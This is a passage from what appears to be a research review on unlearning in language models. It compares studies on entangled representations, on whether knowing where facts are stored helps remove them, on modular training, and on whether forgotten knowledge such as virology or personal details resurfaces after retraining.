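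It is also unclear how much text the models were trained on. Wybitul and colleagues list a batch size of 16, while *Beyond Data Filtering* lists 512 for the same number of steps. If 16 is the full batch, the models were trained on only about 160 million tokens, or 4% of the collection, but 16 may instead be the number of texts on each processor. Either way, the models are tiny by current standards, at 254 million weights, and the least entangled ones come from a special training method. The experiment is good evidence that changing how a model organises a subject can change the side effects of unlearning it, and somewhat weaker evidence that overlapping representations are the reason.

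To separate the explanations directly, researchers could match the models on biology loss before unlearning, for example by training the SGTM models on more biology. If the less entangled models were still damaged only a quarter as much, poor learning of biology could not be the reason.

### Whether it helps to know where knowledge is stored

SGTM also concentrates biology in known weights, which raises the question of whether location alone makes unlearning easier. Many unlearning methods are based on the assumption that it does, so they first look for the weights that store the target and then change only those.

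Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether knowing where facts are stored helps to remove them. They taught two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, about some of TOFU's invented authors by updating only a random 10% of the vectors that feedforward layers use to write their output. They therefore knew where the facts were stored. They then applied unlearning to either the same vectors or an equal number of others. Across four unlearning methods, including RMU, knowing the right location made no statistically significant difference to the balance between forgetting and retention. With negative preference optimisation on Llama, the overall score was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the others, where higher is better.

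This result makes location a less likely explanation for Wybitul and colleagues' findings, but doesn't rule it out. Lee and colleagues varied which weights unlearning could change. They did not compare a model that concentrates its facts in one place with one that spreads them out.

When Lee and colleagues changed only the other vectors, the ones that had learned the facts stayed exactly the same, so the facts were suppressed. Their scores could not show this because they were based only on the model's outputs. The location of the changed vectors might affect how long the forgetting lasts without affecting how selective it looks.

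Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found such a difference when they edited which sport various athletes play. According to Guo and colleagues, methods that look for the parts of a model that most affect its answer tend to find the parts that turn a fact into words. They instead targeted the layers where the model first looks up the fact, which they located by training probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations and noting where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then retrained the edited models on half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back when the edits had targeted the parts with the most effect on the answer, compared with about 20% for the lookup layers. However, the answers are much easier to guess than the dates and birthdays in Deeb and Roger's test, because there are only three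 sports to choose from.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. After making the models unlearn three of the groups, they checked whether the weights that had changed most were the ones that stored the details. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing method scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. A simple method that could change only the weights storing the details scored 0.915.

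That method also made models forget email addresses more durably than any existing method, with fewer addresses coming back after further training on other people's details. For numerical details, however, one existing method was equally resistant even though it targeted weights poorly, and another leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Boglioni and colleagues didn't run the informed method on a random set of weights, and they changed the training objective as well as the location. Their results suggest that changing the right weights makes forgetting more durable, but don't show how much of the benefit comes from location.

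### Whether ordinary models need to share so much

Researchers can train a model so that a subject is easier to remove. The looser version of SGTM does this, and the modules of Roland and colleagues extend the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. At each of seven model sizes, removing the modules gave results close to filtering the subjects out of the training data. Gradually turning a module up from zero restored its subject without changing general performance. Removing a module increased loss mainly on a small number of specialised tokens.

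A further claim is that ordinary models share more between subjects than they need to. A model that keeps biology separate might learn more slowly or know less, in which case the sharing in an ordinary model would be useful. To support the claim, an experiment has to make a subject removable without making the model worse.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights that, with their modules in place, learned both the general text and the specialised subjects about as well as separate models trained on filtered data. They let biology text update the shared weights half of the time, which strict SGTM never allows. The model could therefore learn things from virology papers that were useful elsewhere while keeping most of the virology in its module. However, the scores are based on loss on text, and the two largest sizes were each trained only once.

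Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, went further and made single Wikipedia articles removable. In each layer of a model with 1 billion weights, 500 hidden units were active for all text, and each article also had 100 units chosen at random from a pool of 8,000. Two articles share only about one unit from this pool on average ($100 \times 100 / 8{,}000 = 1.25$), so the model can store six million articles without separate weights for each.

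The training did not specify which facts belonged to a single article. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the separation to interference. The shared units receive conflicting updates from every article, while an article's own units receive far fewer. Those units therefore learn the facts specific to that article first, after which training does little to store them in the shared units. Facts that appear in many articles are repeatedly reinforced in the shared units and stay there. Similarly, in Samanta and colleagues' small networks, a feature faded from the hidden layer because it interfered with the others.

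When the researchers switched off an article's units and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost most of the facts found only in the switched-off article but kept those that other articles also contained. It scored close to a model trained without the article. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, applied to the target article, damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. In a separate experiment with the Harry Potter books, the model relearned the text about as slowly as one that had never seen it. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books with negative preference optimisation recovered within ten steps.

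The separation didn't measurably reduce the model's performance. The model averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size, and recalled about as many facts from individual articles. So at least some of the sharing in the ordinary model wasn't needed for its performance. But both models were weak. On Winogrande, which asks which of two options a pronoun refers to, they scored 53% and 51%, so close to the 50% expected from guessing that the benchmark couldn't show whether separation had done any harm.

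The argument that sharing is unnecessary is therefore stronger for isolated facts and distant subjects than for neighbouring subjects. The dates and names in an article are of little use elsewhere, but results with the weak filter showed that biology articles help a model learn medicine and chemistry. Roland and colleagues warn, as Anthropic did, that some abilities may overlap too much to separate.

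Reasoning may be one of those abilities, and these experiments hardly test it. The Wikipedia models were too small for useful results on WMDP, let alone on long mathematical problems. Researchers could run a better test on Roland and colleagues' larger models by comparing their answers to mathematics and logic problems with and without the virology module.
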